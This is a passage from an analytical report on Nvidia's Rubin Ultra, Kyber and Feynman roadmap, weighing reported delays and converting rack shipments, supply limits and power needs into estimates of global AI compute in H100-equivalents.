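Nvidia has denied that its roadmap changed, but its statements don't specifically answer any of SemiAnalysis's four claims. None of them mentions the midplane, the back-to-back rack, the optics or the number of dies. Neither Nvidia nor any named supplier seems to have confirmed the claims since. The two-die package has the best support, because Taiwanese media reported it before SemiAnalysis did. A Kyber delay also looks more likely than not, because Nvidia could have ended the doubt by saying that Kyber would ship in 2027 and didn't. However, companies often avoid discussing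 unreleased products.

Rubin took a year to go from first chip samples to production shipments. On the same timetable, factories would need to be making samples of the Rubin Ultra GPU by the end of 2026 for it to ship by the end of 2027, so better evidence should be available soon.

### A chip on time in a different machine

Nvidia's advertised rack speed of 15 exaflops follows from the package speed, since 144 packages at 100 petaflops each give 14.4 exaflops. The best guide to the speed of a two-die Rubin Ultra is the existing two-die Rubin package, at 50 petaflops, as The Next Platform notes. That also matches SemiAnalysis's estimate of about half the performance.

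| Rubin Ultra system | Packages | FP4 petaflops per package | FP4 exaflops per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, four dies per package (promised) | 144 | 100 | 14.4 |
| Kyber, two dies per package | 144 | 50 | 7.2 |
| Oberon, four dies per package | 72 | 100 | 7.2 |
| Oberon, two dies per package | 72 | 50 | 3.6 |

If SemiAnalysis is right, customers in 2027 will get the Oberon rack with two dies per package. That rack would deliver 3.6 exaflops, the same as the Rubin rack Nvidia is already shipping. Four of these racks would match one promised Kyber rack in peak speed, but would form four separate domains of 72 packages each. A model too large for one domain would have to send data between racks over a slower network.

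The estimate of 50 petaflops may be too low. Blackwell Ultra had the same number of dies as Blackwell but was 1.5 times as fast in FP4. A similar gain would give Rubin Ultra 75 petaflops and the Oberon rack 5.4 exaflops. Memory would probably grow as well. Even at half a terabyte per package, the rack would hold 36 terabytes of HBM, compared with about 21 in the Rubin rack.

If Nvidia ships this smaller rack in October 2027, Rubin Ultra would arrive on the schedule shown in the March 2025 slide, but with half the promised dies in each package and half the promised packages in each domain. An operator who had wired a building for 600-kilowatt racks would have no racks that needed that much power. The Decoder reports that Nvidia plans to make up the shortfall by selling more Oberon racks, which would help customers who need total computing power more than a large domain.

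### Feynman

In March 2025 Nvidia said little about Feynman beyond its name and release year. A year later it gave a much fuller description. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026) compares the two. The manufacturing process in the table comes from Jon Peddie Research (2026).

| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2028 | 2028 |
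| Compute dies | No details | Stacked vertically |
| Memory | Next-generation HBM | Custom HBM |
| Main processor | Vera | Rosa |
| Manufacturing process | No details | A16, from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC |
| Largest domain | No details | 1,152 packages in eight Kyber racks |

Stacking lets Nvidia add silicon without widening the package, and it shortens the distance between dies. It also makes cooling harder, because heat from one die has to pass through another. Nvidia has never sold a GPU with stacked compute dies, and it plans to introduce them along with a new manufacturing process and a new kind of memory. Rubin Ultra's reported trouble with four dies side by side suggests that such a plan can easily change.

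Nvidia also announced LP40, a processor for the Feynman generation. Nvidia (2026) describes it as the company's next LPU, or language processing unit, the same kind of chip as the Groq one in the Rubin platform. An LPU keeps its data in small, fast memory on the chip. Patel and colleagues expect LP40 to have extra memory stacked on it, and mashdigi's *Nvidia unveils more detailed roadmap for the 2028 Feynman generation* reports that it will connect to the GPUs through NVLink.

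More details of Rosa followed in July. *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Rosa's cores will be faster than Vera's and have more built-in memory, but take up the same area of silicon.

The 1,152-package system depends on Kyber and optical links, both of which SemiAnalysis says are late. Nvidia's written plan uses optics between the racks, but Huang told financial analysts the system would be "all CPO", meaning co-packaged optics throughout. Patel and colleagues expected copper inside each rack and warned that the plan was very likely to change. They also expected Nvidia to offer Feynman in the 72-package Oberon rack, so the GPU could ship in 2028 even if the larger system did not.

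Nvidia promised Feynman for 2028 without giving a more specific date, so it has until December 31 of that year. The test should be the same as for Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, a production shipment to a customer. A 72-package rack would count, because Nvidia never gave a separate date for the 1,152-package system. The package should have the stacked dies and custom memory that Nvidia described in 2026. A package with only a new generation of HBM would meet Nvidia's 2025 promise but not its 2026 one. If Feynman follows Rubin's timetable, factories would have to be making samples by the end of 2027, so a delay should be visible about a year before the deadline.

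## From product dates to the amount of compute

A roadmap can be right about every date and still be a poor guide to how much computing power the world will have, because it contains no quantities. The compute supply that a product adds is:

packages delivered × speed per package × share installed and powered

Nvidia's roadmap predicts only the speed per package and when it will change. Nvidia rarely says how many packages it has sold. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that the company gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Rubin systems with its November 2026 results. The share of packages that is installed depends mostly on customers, builders and electricity companies.

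### A month of Rubin shipments

The best figure for Rubin's volume comes from Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale (very large data centers) and high-performance computing. On December 1, 2026, he said that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month. A thousand racks hold 72,000 GPU packages. At 50 petaflops of FP4 each, that is 3,600 exaflops of new peak capacity every month.

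Customers will get much less than that. The 50 petaflops figure is for inference, and the same racks have a peak of about 2,500 exaflops for FP4 training. Actual throughput is lower than any peak because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs, and some sit idle because of faults. As an illustration, if the racks averaged 40 percent of their training peak, a month's shipment would add about 1,000 exaflops.

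The 3,600 exaflops also shouldn't be added to older totals, which mostly use other number formats. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the main GPU of the Hopper generation. As its *AI Chip Sales* explains, it divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An H100 reaches about 2 petaflops in FP8 and a Rubin package 17.5, so one Rubin counts as nearly nine H100s and a month's shipment as about 640,000. Dividing Rubin's FP4 speed by the H100's FP8 speed would give 1.8 million, almost three times the correct figure.

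Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that he was counting dies. Each package has two, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages in about a year, or about 250,000 a month. At about 2.5 H100e per package, that is roughly 630,000 H100e a month. Rubin is therefore already adding about as much 8-bit capacity a month as Blackwell did on average in its first year, with less than a third as many packages.

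### How many Rubin GPUs in 2026

In late November 2026 the Japanese bank Nomura cut its estimate of Rubin and Rubin Ultra units for the year by 19 percent, from about 2.02 million to 1.63 million. It also lowered its estimate for all of Nvidia's 72-package racks, from 62,000 to 60,000. The two fullest accounts are EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026) and 杨's *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%* (2026). Neither specifies whether a unit is a package or a die. The rack total must include Blackwell, because 60,000 racks hold 4.3 million packages, far more than Nomura's Rubin estimate.

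The 1.63 million is hard to reconcile with Buck's figure. It would fill about 22,600 racks if the units are packages, or 11,300 if they are dies. Production shipments began only in August, so at 1,000 racks a month Nvidia would ship at most 5,000 by the end of December. "More than 1,000" may understate the monthly rate. Apple reportedly paid up to $4 million for each Blackwell Ultra rack, and at that price the $20 billion of Rubin sales in the October quarter would equal 5,000 racks. Rubin racks probably cost more, so the number would be lower.

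More likely, Nomura counts chips at an earlier stage. 杨 describes the number as a forecast of chip supply, and a finished GPU can wait a long time for the rest of its rack. Nomura's 2026 forecast for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and buys through Broadcom, is similarly high, at 3.8 million. Somala and You estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter, 65 percent more than in the second. Shipments would have to more than double in the fourth quarter to reach Nomura's total. The 1.63 million is therefore best treated as GPUs made rather than GPUs delivered, though it is still unclear whether it counts packages or dies.

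The 390,000 units that Nomura removed would have filled 5,400 racks if they were packages or 2,700 if they were dies, but Nomura removed only 2,000 racks. Blackwell racks presumably make up the difference. A count of racks doesn't show how much compute is lost in that substitution. A Blackwell Ultra rack provides 0.36 exaflops in FP8, compared with 1.26 for a Rubin rack, so each replacement loses about 70 percent of the capacity. Nomura expects the loss to be temporary and raised its 2027 estimate from 66,000 racks to 75,000.

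### What limits the number of racks

Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so demand isn't the limit at present. Nomura attributes its lower 2026 estimate to HBM4 factories producing too few usable stacks, a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC, and the difficulty of cooling denser racks.

TSMC packages Nvidia's GPUs with a process called CoWoS, which places the compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of wiring. This assembly is then mounted on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects the package to everything else. Nomura expects CoWoS capacity to grow by nearly 80 percent in 2027, to about 2 million wafers a year, and to reach 2.6 million in 2028. But it expects TSMC to use only about 1.81 million and 2.34 million in those years, because there won't be enough memory, processors, circuit boards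 and substrates to match the full capacity. On these figures, a forecast of GPU output based on packaging capacity alone would be about 10 percent too high.

A Rubin rack has 576 stacks of HBM4 memory, so building 1,000 racks a month takes 576,000 stacks. Samsung has started selling HBM4 for Rubin in volume, which makes Nvidia less dependent on SK Hynix.

Substrate supply will take longer to expand. Nvidia (2026) announced on November 17 that Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, would expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production is due to begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is planned for the third quarter of 2028. On that schedule, the expansion would come too late to help much in Rubin Ultra's first year, but at about the right time for Feynman.

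Nvidia's financial commitments show that it plans to sell much more than it does now. Shilov reported in November that they had risen to $390 billion, and that commitments to suppliers and customers together came to $540 billion. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 percent, so the products it sold in the October quarter cost it around $29 billion. At that rate, the $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production if all of it went to parts and manufacturing.

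Commitments are weaker evidence of what customers will receive. They are in dollars, so they grow when memory becomes more expensive, even if Nvidia orders no more of it. Nomura expects worldwide revenue from AI servers to rise by 143 percent in 2027, but the number of servers by only 54 percent. The difference reflects both faster machines and costlier parts. A shortage of one part can also hold up a rack for which Nvidia has bought all the others, and governments can block shipments of finished machines. In late November, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, as the United States tightened controls on Chinese access to advanced chips.

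### Electricity, and the cost of a late rack

A delivered rack can't run until it has a building and a power connection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Assuming three months between sale and operation, 16 million of them were running. Sales were growing so fast that this short delay left a fifth of the stock idle.

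Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell containers with seven Rubin racks already installed. Nvidia says these can cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days, but only where the site is ready. Kress gave a planning figure for Ohio of about 200 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, or one rack. At that rate, 1,000 racks a month would need about 200 megawatts of new power each month, and Nomura's 75,000 racks for 2027 would need about 15 gigawatts.

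Plenty of AI data center capacity is planned. Nomura tracks 79.7 gigawatts, but considers only about 37 confirmed or on schedule. It expects growth in server shipments to slow to about 3 percent in 2028. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to go from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to more than 13 a year later, and Nomura appears to expect about 7 of those 10 additional gigawatts. Nomura thinks SpaceX and the smaller cloud companies could buy 55 to 60 percent of Nvidia's racks in 2027, so delays at a handful of sites could hold back much of Nvidia's volume.

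An operator with a fixed supply of electricity should compare racks by computing power per kilowatt.

| Rack | Power | FP4 exaflops | FP4 petaflops per kW | FP8 petaflops per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | About 120 kW | 0.72 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Blackwell Ultra | About 134 kW | 1.1 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Rubin | About 200 kW | 3.6 | 18 | 6.3 |
| Kyber with Rubin Ultra, as promised | 600 kW | 14.4 | 24 | 8.3 |

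Blackwell Ultra is rated for 200 watts more per package than Blackwell, the product it replaced, and is slightly less efficient in FP8.

Rubin's power draw is the least certain number in the table. It comes from the Ohio estimate for a whole site, so the rack alone may draw less. At 150 kilowatts, Rubin would match Kyber's FP4 efficiency. The upper limit is about 270 kilowatts, the most that the copper bars in Nvidia's newest Oberon racks can carry at 54 volts. At that power, Rubin would deliver only 13 petaflops per kilowatt.

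By the table's figures, the promised Kyber rack is four times as fast as a Rubin rack but draws three times as much power. An operator with 100 megawatts for racks alone could run 166 Kyber racks, with about 2,400 exaflops, or 500 Rubin racks, with 1,800. Without Kyber, that operator would lose a quarter of the expected computing power, rather than the three-quarters that a comparison of single racks suggests. The loss would be nearly half if Rubin racks draw the full 270 kilowatts.

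The reported change to Rubin Ultra's package, from four dies to two, could also reduce the total supply of compute by less than it reduces the speed of each package. The same number of dies would fill twice as many packages, each half as fast, so the total would stay the same, provided that Nvidia can get enough substrates and racks for the extra packages.

Some customers would still lose computing time. Many large models consist partly of smaller networks called experts, which developers spread over many GPUs. Each token goes through only a few experts, but the GPUs have to exchange data at almost every step. When a model spans several NVLink domains, expensive GPUs wait for the slower traffic between racks.

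Nvidia now advertises Rubin by its output per unit of power. In July it promised about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the original Blackwell rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). Peak FP4 speed per kilowatt rises only about threefold in the table, so the rest of the gain would have to come from memory, software and the choice of test.

Software can also increase the number of racks a site can power. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum. Buck said in a talk transcribed by Andy730 in *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进* that software which keeps racks below a set power limit allows up to 40 percent more of them on the same supply. If so, the software could be worth about as much to an operator short of power as the move from Rubin to Kyber.

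### The world total

Estimates of total AI compute depend on sales data, which are incomplete. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses executives' comments to split each quarter's revenue among products, then divides each product's revenue by its estimated price. This gave 2.54 million Blackwell packages through October 2025, about 15 percent below Huang's figure. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates. Most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

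Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A summary, *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), gives a range of 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year and puts Nvidia's share of capacity at more than 60 percent, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest.

Growth has since slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually slow to the same rate. The data end before Nvidia recorded any Rubin sales, and Epoch AI says that a lull between chip generations may explain some signs of a further slowdown. If the total grew 2.6-fold in 2026,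 it would end the year at about 50 million H100e, and a month of Rubin shipments would add a little over 1 percent to it.

The roadmap covers only the part of this growth that comes from faster chips. In FP8, Nvidia's best package went from 2 petaflops in late 2022 to 5 in late 2024, stayed at 5 with Blackwell Ultra, and rose to 17.5 with Rubin. Speed therefore grew about 1.8-fold a year if the period ends just after Rubin's release, but only 1.3-fold if it ends just before. If total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of packages would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.9 to 2.6. The higher figure is closer for now, because nearly all the GPUs in use are older than Rubin. The gain in speed also came partly from more silicon, since the H100 had one compute die and its successors have two.

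Other data suggest that the number of chips matters at least as much as the speed of each one. According to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, an Epoch study found that the performance of the largest AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. In the third quarter of 2026, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled while the number of chips rose by 65 percent, so the average chip was about 20 percent faster.

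However, peak speed doesn't capture all of the improvement. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run AI agents, which work through many steps on their own, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Nvidia's roadmap also leaves out competitors' chips. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, slightly more than Nvidia would add in three months at 1,000 Rubin racks a month. Nomura expects Google's TPU volume to rise from 3.8 million chips in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027. OpenAI and Meta have each committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*.

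AMD and Google compete with Nvidia for some of the same packaging and memory. Nomura had expected AMD to get 135,000 CoWoS wafers but now thinks AMD may need more. If AMD or Google gets more, Nvidia may get less, so a shortfall at Nvidia doesn't necessarily mean less computing power in the world.

Who gets the chips also matters for forecasts of AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) together had less than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, under a quarter of the compute in operation. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

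AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also counts in H100e. Forecasting in that unit requires assuming a speed for chips that aren't yet on sale, and Nvidia's roadmap is an obvious source. A forecaster who used the March 2025 slide for Rubin would have been within 5 percent of the chip's final FP8 speed. But the slide didn't include the number of packages, which is also needed to calculate total compute, and Nomura was still changing its estimate of that number for 2026 by a fifth with a month of the year left.
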